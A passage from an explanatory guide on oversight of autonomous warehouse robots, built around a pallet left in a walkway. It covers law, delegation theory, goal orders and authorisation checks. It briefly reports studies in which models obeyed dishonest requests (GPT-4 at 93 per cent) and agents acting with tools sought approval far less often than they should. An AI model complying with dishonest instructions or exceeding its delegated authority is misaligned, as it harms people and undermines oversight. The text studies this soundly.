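- These orders may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

At dock 4, an alert with only the words "plan changed" would probably not be enough, because a busy supervisor wouldn't know from it that someone could get hurt. But the robot can give a better warning only if its data include the walkway.

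The powers on this list would also have been of limited use. The supervisor could have stopped the robot before it put pallet 7 down, but once it had, they could not have used the supervisory function to make it pick the pallet up again. The regulation deliberately gives supervisors no power to set subgoals. This is sensible, because a remote supervisor may see the site only through cameras and could easily order something dangerous. The control system must therefore perform its safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a supervisor's order.

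Read literally, the regulation lets the supervisor stop the machine remotely only when its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see it. This looks like a drafting mistake, because that is when a remote stop matters least. A deployer should find out what the robot does if the camera feed fails, and who on site can reach its emergency stop.

These rules don't limit the number of machines per supervisor, so they wouldn't prevent one person from overseeing 12 robots. They require surveillance that is "non permanent", so the supervisory function can be active while nobody is looking at the screen. Because the law covers design and construction, its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. It gives the supervisor powers but no list of duties, which must come from the employer or from other laws.

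The regulation also requires autonomous machines to work in an enclosed zone, to detect people and obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment. These measures mainly prevent collisions. The driver at dock 4 tripped over a pallet the robot had already left there, so even perfect collision avoidance would not have helped. A more relevant rule requires the manufacturer's instructions to specify the characteristics of the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. A deployer can compare these with its own floor before buying the robot.

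A deployer may take on the manufacturer's duties by making a "substantial modification" to the robot. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Installing a different planning model is a digital change that could make the robot much worse at choosing where to put pallets. But no guard or stronger frame would fix that, so the deployer could greatly change the robot's behaviour without legally becoming its manufacturer.

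Germany gives the supervisors of driverless road vehicles more to do. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required "technical supervision" by a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres for it. If, for example, a lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle puts itself into a low-risk state, such as stopping with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if those data are good enough and it would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out.

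The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when it signals that this is necessary, respond to fault signals, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and ensure that someone performs the technical supervision.

These duties mostly begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch it constantly. But a vehicle that fails to detect a problem sends no signal. Still, the German procedure would suit dock 4 better than the Machinery Regulation's short list of orders. On finding rack 12 full, the robot would stop with pallet 7 on its forks, send a picture of the floor space it proposed to use, and wait for the supervisor. If the supervisor was busy, the work would be delayed, but the walkway would stay clear.

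### Making a company answer for the driving

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving road vehicle only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody, on board or elsewhere, is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can immediately intervene in the driving. A company therefore can't get a vehicle authorised by hiring people to watch a screen and take over at the last second.

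Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to meet the test. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent. Regulators can fine it if the vehicle breaks traffic rules, and it can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding information it should disclose.

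The person in the driving seat becomes a "user in charge" while the self-driving feature is on. They are immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as running a red light, but remain responsible for other matters, including insurance. They lose the immunity if the vehicle asks them to take over and they have not done so by the end of the time allowed, which must be long enough for them to prepare and take control.

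Some authorised vehicles will travel with no user in charge, for example when everyone on board is a passenger in the back. A licensed operator must then take responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The self-driving entity and the licensed operator may be the same company or different ones. Compensation for injured people follows separate rules.

In June 2025 the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

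The British approach gives the main duty to the company that can change the software. This makes sense for cars because the rules of the road are much the same everywhere, so a developer can learn them in advance. But a warehouse robot's manufacturer doesn't decide where a customer paints its walkways or how full it keeps its racks. Making the manufacturer answer for everything the robot does would leave out the customer, who knows the site.

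The Act's definition of autonomy is more useful to a warehouse because a deployer can ask whether its robot would still be safe if nobody were ready to intervene. The robot at dock 4 would not have been, so the remote supervisor was part of the safety system and should have had the time and equipment for that job.

### Excluding the person who merely asks

A customer who orders lunch for delivery by robot sets an end goal but knows nothing about the route and can't affect it. Several US states therefore exclude customers from their definitions of an operator.

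Section 552A.0003 of the Texas Transportation Code (2019) treats the business that runs a delivery robot as its operator while the robot is in use. A person does not become the operator solely by requesting a delivery or service, or by dispatching the robot. But an employee or other agent of the business who controls the robot outside the scope of their job becomes the operator instead. For example, an employee who borrows a delivery robot to move a friend's furniture would be its operator.

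Washington State passed a similar law in 2019. It defines the operator as an employee or agent of the business who can control or monitor the robot, so the operator is an individual. But it has the same two exclusions, for people who request a delivery or service and for people who only arrange and dispatch it.

The Texas exclusion applies only to people who "solely" request or dispatch, so it doesn't protect someone who also does something else, such as taking manual control. The business counts as the operator only for deciding whether the robot has complied with traffic laws, which leaves open who must compensate an injured pedestrian. The Texas Transportation Code's *Chapter 552A. Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* also has a separate category for cargo carriers that stay within 25 feet of a human operator and let that person actively monitor them.

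The Texas Transportation Code requires one of the business's agents to have "the capability to monitor or exercise physical control over" the robot's navigation and operation. Because of the "or", a business could apparently comply by employing someone who can watch the robot drive into a wheelchair user's path but cannot stop it.

It is easy to justify excluding the customer, but harder to justify excluding the dispatcher in every case. A dispatcher may know that there is ice on the pavement or that a school is about to finish for the day, and can delay the robot. The shift leader at dock 4 was more like a dispatcher than a customer. They asked for the result and started the robot, the two acts that Texas excludes, but they could also have checked the racks or moved the deadline. Under a Texas-style rule, the company would be the operator but could still hold the shift leader accountable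 for how they did their job.

### Choosing people who can oversee the robot

The EU's AI Act describes in general terms what kind of person should supervise a robot, which the laws above barely do. The Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

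Article 14 places the matching duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice problems, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

Authority is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. A well-trained supervisor may know that the robot should stop but hesitate because the last person who delayed a lorry got a warning from the manager. Support can be as simple as a colleague who takes over the other 11 robots while the supervisor deals with one.

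*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as certain uses in employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a deployer could buy one after the deadline and not owe these duties.

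Under the same amendment, only a few provisions of the AI Act will apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's list of AI Act rules that these requirements must reflect includes the design requirements, among them human oversight, and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but it omits Article 26. A manufacturer will therefore have to design the robot so that people can oversee it, but the amendment will not require a warehouse to appoint someone competent to do so.

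It is also unclear whether the planner at dock 4 would count as high-risk. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or automation, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer could say that the planner only makes storage more efficient, while the driver's lawyer would cite the pallet as evidence that its failure endangers people. The answer may also depend on whether an outside body must assess the machine.

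The deployer can still have duties in two ways. If software also assigns work to employees based on their behaviour, or monitors their performance, it can be high-risk under Annex III, and Article 26 would then apply to it from December 2027. More importantly, EU workplace safety law already requires employers to choose equipment suited to the hazards of the site. Employers who share a workplace must also coordinate and inform each other about risks, so the warehouse company should have told the visiting driver's employer that robots sometimes put pallets on the floor.

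A deployer can follow Article 26 even if it doesn't apply. Giving supervisors training, authority and support costs money, but a company would probably struggle to defend choosing supervisors who lack them.

### A role table for dock 4

The warehouse company can record these roles in a table, with a person, a power and a duty in each row. The table should name people rather than departments, so that a specific person is responsible for answering an alert at 05:40. The names here are invented.

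| Role | Person | Power | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site manager | Helen Marsh | Withdraw any robot from use; set staffing levels | Fill every role on every shift; limit the robots per supervisor; warn visiting firms |
| Floor safety lead | Omar Said | Edit the robot's map and standing rules | Bar storage in walkways; update the map when the floor changes |
| Goal-setter | Priya Nair, shift leader | Change or cancel the goal and its deadline | State the result, the deadline and anything unusual on the floor |
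| Person who authorises activation | Priya Nair | Refuse or delay the start | Confirm that the racks have enough space before starting |
| Remote supervisor | Tom Reyes | See the robot and its surroundings; stop it; approve or reject a new storage place | Judge each proposal; call the floor worker if something needs moving |
| Floor worker | Lena Fischer | Enter the dock, move pallets and close the walkway | Clear obstructions when Reyes calls |
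| Manufacturer's safety contact | Daniel Cho | Change the planning software; warn customers | Explain what the robot may do when it replans; investigate reported faults |

Nair appears twice because the same person may set the goal and authorise the start. These have separate rows because they are different duties, and Marsh could give the second one to somebody else. The visiting driver has no row, since they have no power over the robot.

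Each person needs enough power to carry out their duty. Suppose Reyes's row had said "Power: stop and start the robot. Duty: keep walkways clear." Stopping the robot would not have moved pallet 7 once it was on the floor, so Reyes would have had a duty they could not perform, and the company could easily have blamed them. Marsh could narrow the duty to stopping the robot in time, but then nobody would be responsible for a pallet already in the walkway. Adding Fischer to the table solves the problem, provided that Reyes has Fischer's phone number and Fischer is available when called.

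People may also be assigned powers they can't use in practice. If the manufacturer has locked the robot's standing rules, Said can't bar storage in walkways, and Cho has to take over that duty until Said gets access. If Marsh reprimands shift leaders whenever a dock is late, Nair will rarely use the power to delay. And if the robot treats 30 seconds of silence as approval, Reyes loses the power to reject a storage place whenever another robot needs attention. The robot should wait for an answer, even if that means dock 4 isn't clear by 06:00.

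Marsh can test the table before the first shift by putting a pallet in the walkway, sending Reyes the alert, and timing how long somebody takes to move the pallet. If nobody knows who should go, or the person who goes can't find a pallet truck, the table needs to be revised.

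## Writing the goal and its limits

Priya Nair, the shift leader in the role table, has to state the result, the deadline and anything unusual on the floor. This takes less than a minute, but it is the most important decision anyone makes about a robot that plans its own work. Someone using a joystick can correct a mistake with the next movement, but the planning software derives every movement from Nair's one instruction, including those it plans after Nair has moved on to other work.

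### Open and closed delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish two ways of handing over a task. In closed delegation, the delegator fixes the steps and the delegate only carries them out. In open delegation, the delegator leaves some or all of the steps to the delegate and may specify only the result. "Take pallet 7 to rack 12 by the north aisle" is almost closed, though the robot still has to adjust its steering. "Have dock 4 clear by 06:00" is very open. An order can also leave open whether to act. If Nair had said "clear the dock if it gets too full", the robot's software would have had to determine what counts as too full.

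People often choose open delegation because they lack local, up-to-date knowledge. Nair couldn't know at the start of the shift which racks would be free at 05:40, and a closed order to put pallet 7 in rack 12 would have failed. The disadvantage is that a delegate that can solve problems is also more likely to do something unexpected.

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify these surprises by how far the delegate departs from the request. In "overhelp", it does more than the delegator asked, as when a robot clears dock 5 as well. In "critical help", it achieves the requested result by a different method, which is what happened to pallet 7 if Nair expected every pallet to go into a rack. In "hyper-critical help", it serves an interest that the delegator left out and doesn't deliver what they asked for. For example, a robot might leave dock 4 full because the only free floor was a walkway, and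 Nair should welcome that. A good order therefore makes clear which departures are welcome.

It should also specify who checks the work. The delegator can check it, assign the check to the delegate or a third party, or leave the work unchecked. At dock 4 the robot checked its own work, and only for pallets on the dock.

### Choosing how much of the plan to fix

Nair can dictate some steps and leave the rest to the robot. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed delegation interfaces, which let a person decide how much of a plan to specify each time they give an order. The person and the machine share a model of the work, arranged in levels from whole jobs down to small steps, and the person can give instructions at any level. The idea comes from a sports team's playbook, in which a short name stands for a play and the players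 fill in the details.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions. The mission leader selects "Airfield Denial" and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The leader can leave the rest to the planning software or also choose the aircraft, route or formation. Five selections can be enough for a workable plan involving several aircraft. If the leader's demands conflict, for example because the target is too far for the available fuel, the software reports that it can't find a plan.

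Miller's scheme has five kinds of instruction: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and a set of priorities for situations nobody anticipated. The first four come with a duty to report back if the delegate can't comply. Nair gave the robot only a goal, so it had no instructions about what to avoid and no priorities to apply when rack 12 was full.

Miller (2014) points out in *Trust and Delegation* that more detailed orders take longer to give. Discussing the plan takes longer still. It makes sense to specify the parts of a task where a mistake would be serious. Nair can let the robot choose which pallet to move first, because the sequence hardly matters, but should restrict where the pallets may go.

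Miller also compares delegation to a contract in which the supervisor agrees not to blame a subordinate who stays within the instructions. The comparison helps in judging the people involved, even though blaming a robot is useless. If the robot obeyed the order and somebody got hurt, an investigator should look first at the order and the standing rules behind it.

### The dock 4 order, rewritten

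A sound goal order has eight parts. The table shows how Nair might fill them in, using the people from the role table and an invented overflow area called bay C.

| Part | Nair's order | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Move all eight pallets from dock 4 to free rack slots or bay C. Lena Fischer then checks the dock and the route. | A "clear" dock with the obstruction moved elsewhere | A few minutes of Fischer's time |
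| Deadline | 06:00. If the job will run late, tell Nair by 05:45 and keep to every limit below. | Dangerous shortcuts to save time | A lorry may have to wait |
| Area | Dock 4, the main aisle, racks 10 to 16 and bay C | Driving where people don't expect a robot | Free racks elsewhere stay empty |
| Forbidden means | Put no pallets on the floor outside bay C. Don't stack pallets or move stored goods. | Pallet 7 in the walkway; crushed or lost stock | The robot can't make room in a full rack |
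| Protected people and things | Keep walkways, fire doors and exits clear, during the job and afterwards. Cross a walkway only when it is empty, and never stop in one. | Obstructions of any kind, including the robot itself | Waiting at crossings |
| Resources | One robot, down to 20 per cent battery | A robot with a flat battery in the aisle | No second robot if the job runs late |
| Conditions for stopping | Stop if a load shifts, a person enters the dock or the link to Tom Reyes fails. | Work that is unsafe or that nobody can supervise | Many interruptions on a busy night |
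| Matters to refer back | Ask Reyes before using any other storage place, or doing anything that affects another firm's people or goods. Wait for an answer. | A new plan that nobody has approved | The robot stands idle while Reyes is busy |

With this order, the robot would have taken pallet 7 to bay C, or waited for an answer from Reyes if bay C was also full.

The line about the deadline also ranks the instructions. Without it, Nair would have asked for punctuality and clear walkways but not specified which mattered more, and the planning software would have had to choose when the two conflicted.

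Limits reduce flexibility in a way that is easy to describe mathematically. Let *A* be the set of plans that achieve the result, and let *L*₁ to *L*ₙ be the sets of plans that obey each limit. The robot may then choose only from

A ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

which is the set of plans that achieve the result and obey every limit. Another limit can leave this set unchanged or make it smaller, but can never enlarge it. With enough limits it may be empty, so an order with many limits particularly needs a person to whom the robot can turn.

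Nair shouldn't have to write all this every night. Omar Said, the floor safety lead, can store the permanent limits as standing rules. That leaves a short form, which Nair is more likely to fill in properly at the end of a long shift.

Telling a robot to ask whenever it is unsure may not be enough. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on when to act and when to ask first, using 156 office scenarios involving matters such as files, purchases and messages. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. But when a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent. People aren't a reliable standard for unwritten rules, since the three human annotators all chose the same response in only 79 scenarios.

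These were software agents, and a robot must also recognise from its cameras that a rule applies. Still, the results favour writing down exactly which steps the robot must refer back. Steps that affect outsiders belong on that list. In Pochampally's tests, whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models' willingness to act, but visibility does seem to matter to users. *Assistant or Actor* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, found that they withdrew trust when an action was irreversible and visible to others. The study also describes "delegation regret", in which the output is correct but the agent has exceeded the authority the user meant to give. Nair would probably feel this on seeing an empty dock and a blocked walkway.

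### Mission definitions

Engineers working on unmanned submarines have developed a more formal kind of order, called a mission definition. It divides a mission into a few goals and attaches constraints to each goal or to the whole mission. In one example, the submarine must search an area, take a sample and meet another vehicle. One constraint requires it to stay either at least 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

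Each goal can end in three ways: it succeeds, it fails, or the vehicle is about to break a constraint. The person writing the mission must specify what happens next in each case. A goal that takes too long counts as a failure. At this top level the mission can't loop back to an earlier goal, so it must eventually end. The dock 4 order could look like this:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails | If a limit is about to break |
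|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Store the pallets in free rack slots | Goal 5 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Store the remaining pallets in bay C | Goal 5 | Goal 3 | Goal 3 |
| 3. Stop clear of walkways and ask Reyes for a place | Goal 4 | Stop and call Nair | Stop and call Nair |
| 4. Store the remaining pallets where Reyes says | Goal 5 | Stop and call Nair | Stop and call Nair |
| 5. Have Fischer check the dock and the route | Report finished | Stop and call Nair | Stop and call Nair |

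This chart allows 27 runs from start to finish, few enough for Nair and Said to go through them all before the first shift. If each of the eight pallets had its own goal, with three possible outcomes and the job continuing after each, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 runs. The top level therefore has to stay short, with the details of driving and lifting at lower levels.

The most useful feature for a deployer is a software check that rejects a mission before it starts unless the vehicle can carry out every goal and detect when it is about to break any constraint. If Nair told a robot to keep walkways clear but its map didn't include them, this check would reveal the problem before the robot moved. Without it, everyone might assume the rule was working.

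The engineers argue that people can't properly accept responsibility for a robot if AI reasoning controls the top level of its mission, because nobody can test every path in advance. They accept using AI to achieve a single goal within the chart. That seems a reasonable compromise for dock 4, where a language model could choose among the free rack slots but could not add "use the nearest floor" as a new goal. The evidence for the method is modest, because the engineers tested missions with success and failure branches in the open sea but showed the constraint branch only in simulation.

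### Vague goals and honesty

A vague goal can also change how the person who sets it behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. The real rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

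In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those offered a machine used it. The samples matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The table's results for the second study leave out people who turned the machine down. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how precise the estimates are.

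| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest (%) | Range, study 1 | Range, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95 | 90–98 | 93–99 |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75 | 67–81 | 67–84 |
| Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | about 50 | 43–60 | 37–58 |
| Set a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16 | 8–19 | 10–25 |

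Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that a goal lets people get a dishonest result without spelling out the dishonest act. Someone writing rules has to enter "if the die shows 1, report 6", while someone using the dial only has to turn it towards profit.

The dial may exaggerate the difference, though. It had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But random choice doesn't explain everything, because it would have put only a sixth of the dishonest choices at the maximum. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development puts the share between a third and a half in its press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead of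 counting honest people.

Plain-language instructions led to much less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. The writers described about 25 per cent of their instructions as asking for cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a fourth study, participants played a tax game and told an agent how much of their earnings to declare. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9 per cent of income, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

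The bigger difference was in how often agents obeyed dishonest requests. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the instructions for four models. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the result supports telling a robot which methods are forbidden instead of asking it to "work safely".

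Suppose Nair knows the racks are nearly full and has seen the robot leave pallets in walkways before. Nair would never write "put pallet 7 in the walkway", but might say "have dock 4 clear by 06:00" and avoid thinking about how the robot will do it. The experiments suggest that people are tempted to do this. Requiring the order to state where the pallets may go makes it harder to avoid thinking about the method.

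These experiments don't show that vague goals cause more accidents. The participants who cheated wanted the false reports, whereas probably nobody at dock 4 wanted a blocked walkway. The die-roll task put at most 25 cents at stake, nobody could get hurt, and no manager or colleague would ask about it the next day. The dial also presented an explicit choice between accuracy and profit, while a spoken goal usually leaves that choice implicit. Nair's order was more like the plain-language instructions, so the dial results don't imply that only 12 to 16 per cent of shift leaders would give a robot an honest goal.

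### Can anyone list every forbidden step?

No order can rule out every unwanted thing a robot might do. Miller observes that football rule books generally don't ban guns, because players share the rules of their society as well as those of the game. A robot may not share society's rules, and someone who tried to write them all down would be programming the robot rather than giving it an order. It may therefore seem unfair to criticise Nair for not mentioning walkways, since any order would have left out many other things too.

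Describing conditions instead of steps helps cover hazards that nobody thought of. "Don't put pallets in the walkway" prevents one mistake, whereas "Keep the walkway clear" also covers loose wrapping, a broken rack shelf and the robot's own parking place. Built-in protections can cover some of the remaining hazards. Miller gives the example of oil refineries, where controllers give commands within a set of fail-safe behaviours that the plant already has. Today's planning models also contain a lot of information about ordinary hazards, but many of their plans in the *CAPSafe* tests were still unsafe.

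A better reply is that the goal-setter is responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm, not for each step the robot takes. Nair could not have predicted that pallet 7 would end up in that walkway at that time. But if Nair knew that the robot sometimes leaves pallets on the floor, a blocked passage was a foreseeable kind of harm. The same would be true if the robot had left the pallet in a lift. If the robot's radio had silenced the fire alarm, Nair would have had no reason to expect it, and the question of responsibility would then be one for the manufacturer. The law of negligence also uses foreseeability as a test, but it has its own rules.

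This reply depends on how broadly one describes the harm. If the description is as broad as "someone gets hurt", almost everything is foreseeable and Nair answers for all of it, whereas nothing is foreseeable if it is as narrow as "a driver trips over pallet 7". A sensible description points to a precaution the person could have taken. "Pallets blocking places where people walk" does this, because one line in the order would have prevented it. But if nobody had told Nair that the robot uses the floor when the racks are full, Nair had no reason to write that line. In that case Nair is the wrong person to criticise, and the site manager, Helen Marsh, should explain why nobody passed on the information.

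Almost any accident looks foreseeable in hindsight, so before the robot's first shift, Marsh can ask Nair, Said and Fischer to write down the kinds of harm they expect and the limit that deals with each. After an accident, that list would be better evidence of what they could foresee than anyone's memory.

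## Checking the plan and authorising activation

After Priya Nair has written the order, she must also decide whether the robot may start, since the role table gives her both jobs. This requires a separate judgement because a sensible goal doesn't justify starting a robot whose emergency stop is broken.

An operator who activates the robot gives permission for hours of work at once, including movements that nobody has planned yet. With a joystick, the operator gives permission moment by moment and can withdraw it by letting go.

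### What the authoriser vouches for

Nair can vouch that certain conditions held at the start and that there were good reasons to believe they did, but can't promise that the robot will do no harm. Nair can count the free rack slots in person but has to rely on Omar Said for the robot's map and on Daniel Cho, the manufacturer's safety contact, for tests of the planning software. Relying on them is reasonable as long as their information is recent and nothing contradicts it. If Nair walks past a freshly painted walkway and the map dates from last month, Nair should delay the start and call Said.

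A form should therefore not ask Nair to certify that "the robot is safe". Nair cannot check such a broad claim, and the company could use the signature to shift blame after an accident. The form should list the conditions Nair checked and name the people responsible for the rest.

Nair also needs to approve the same instructions that the robot will follow. The engineers who developed mission definitions for unmanned submarines insist that a mission's meaning must not change between approval and execution. A robot that takes spoken goals must therefore display its interpretation before it starts. If the screen showed "Finished when: no pallets on dock 4. Storage limits: none", Nair would have a good chance of noticing the missing rule about walkways.

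### Six checks before the start

The site must lie within the robot's operating limits. Nair compares the night's conditions, including the floor, lighting and loads, with those in which the robot has been shown to work safely. The limits should cover planning as well as driving. A robot that stores pallets well in a half-empty warehouse may plan badly in a full one, so Nair should check that there are more free slots than pallets. With exactly eight slots for eight pallets, a colleague who fills rack 12 can force the robot to replan.

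The robot must be fit for the job. Nair or a technician checks the battery, brakes, forks and sensors, and the versions of the map and the planning software.

Someone must preview or simulate the plan. The first plan for dock 4 would probably have looked fine, so the preview should include likely problems. Nair or Said could mark rack 12 as full in the simulation and see where pallet 7 goes.

People nearby need protection for the whole job, including those who haven't arrived yet. Nair can't infer much about the dock at 05:40 from seeing it empty at 04:00. Nair should check when visiting drivers are due and either arrange for somebody to meet them, close the walkway, or keep the robot away from it.

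Stopping must work, and somebody should test it by stopping the robot. The distance it travels after someone presses the button is roughly

d = vt + v² / 2a

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the rate at which it slows down. Suppose that a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and slows by 1 metre per second every second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds from the button on the robot, it stops in about 1.4 metres. If the remote stop takes two seconds to get through, it needs about 4.1 metres, which could be the difference between a fright and a broken leg.

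Finally, a named supervisor must be ready. Tom Reyes should confirm that they know the goal, can see the robot and have time to respond. Being on shift isn't enough if Reyes is already dealing with two other robots. Lena Fischer should also confirm that they can reach the dock, since Reyes can't move a pallet remotely.

If any check fails, the robot stays where it is until somebody fixes the problem or Nair changes the order.

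### Checking an AI's plan for Mars

NASA's engineers have even more reason to check a plan before a rover carries it out. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so they can't watch the rover drive and intervene in time.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first drives on another planet that an AI had planned. According to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields, and produced a route with waypoints. Before sending the commands, the laboratory's engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

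The engineers also checked the route themselves. Anthropic, the model's developer, reports in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that only minor changes were necessary. Ground-level pictures that the AI had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor, so the rover drivers defined the route there more precisely. They had good reason to be careful about sand, because an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

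A reviewer who has information the planner lacked can find mistakes that a simulation repeats. If the warehouse's simulation uses the same outdated map as the robot, a plan that blocks a new walkway will pass, so somebody has to check the plan against the actual floor.

JPL's engineers estimate that AI will halve the time they spend planning routes. Two successful drives aren't enough evidence to justify saving more time by dropping the human review, because they don't show how often the other checks would catch a bad route. The engineers also had an advantage over Nair because they approved the waypoints the rover would use, and its navigation system only had to steer around obstacles between them. The robot at dock 4 could choose a new destination after Nair had left.

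### Three forms of authorisation

A deployer can ask for approval of the whole mission, of each stage, or of each risky step. The table compares these options for the night when rack 12 was full. It assumes the job has three stages: the first four pallets, the last four, and a final check.

| Approval for | What the approver sees | Approvals that night | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mission | The goal, the limits and the first plan | 1 | Nobody reviews later plans |
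| Each stage | The result so far and the plan for the next stage | 3 | The robot waits even if nothing is wrong |
| Each risky step | One proposed action and its surroundings | 2, including the start | The robot may not recognise a step as risky |

Approving the whole mission at once works well when the limits are tight and the site changes little. Approving each stage gives somebody a regular reason to look at the dock, but pallet 7 could still have gone unnoticed. If a colleague filled rack 12 after the second stage began, the plan Nair approved would already have been out of date.

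Operators can approve risky steps at the right moment, as long as the robot requests approval. It is more likely to do so if it has a written list of the steps that need approval, like the one in Nair's rewritten order.

If each request takes two minutes to judge properly, Reyes can handle at most 30 an hour, or 2.5 for each of the 12 robots, with no time for anything else. Four requests per robot each hour would take 96 minutes to judge, and Reyes would soon start approving without looking. For dock 4, the best arrangement is probably one approval for the whole mission within firm limits, plus a separate approval for each step on a short list.

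### Fixing in advance who controls each stage

Control can also be divided between the robot and a person before the job starts. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* (Small, Lee and Mann, 2018) describes a system in which the job's plan assigns selected stages to automated control and the rest to a human operator. Software tracks whether each stage has reached its goal and then moves the job on to the next, so the operator doesn't have to decide when to switch.

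Small and colleagues argue that this division lets people know their responsibilities before the job begins, reduces confusion and lets them plan rest breaks. They evaluated an implementation with engineering tests and a usability study, and concluded that the approach was viable. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the system prevents accidents or works for someone supervising 12 robots.

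At dock 4, the robot could control the stage in which pallets go into racks. Reyes would decide where to put any leftover pallets, and Fischer would do the final check. The company could also stagger the robots' schedules so that Reyes never had to take over two at once.

Small and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits places that are reasonably well known or predictable. Even in a predictable warehouse, somebody may fill the wrong rack, so the plan needs a stage for unexpected problems, with a person in charge of it. The automatic tracking must also be accurate. If the software records a pallet as stored when it is hanging off the edge of a rack, responsibility may pass to the next person before the previous stage is safe.

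### When authorisation should expire

Nair's checks cover the warehouse at one moment, so the permission based on them shouldn't last indefinitely. It should end when the job is finished or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. It should also end if the robot loses contact with Reyes, develops a fault or makes an emergency stop. Otherwise someone might restart the robot at noon, with people all over the dock, based on a check Nair made before dawn.

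As a rule of thumb, a change of plan requires a new approval if the new plan breaks a limit in the order or depends on something nobody has checked. If every change required approval, there would be little point in giving the robot a goal.

| Change | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves pallet 8 before pallet 7 | No | The places and limits stay the same |
| It uses a different free slot in racks 10 to 16 | No | The order already allows this |
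| It wants to use the floor outside bay C | Yes, from Reyes | The order forbids this without Reyes's approval |
| It needs to work past 06:00 | Yes, from Nair | Different people may be on the dock |
| Another supervisor replaces Reyes | Yes, from Nair | Nair confirmed only that Reyes was ready |
| Cho's company updates the planning software | Yes, from Nair, after new tests | The earlier tests covered different software |

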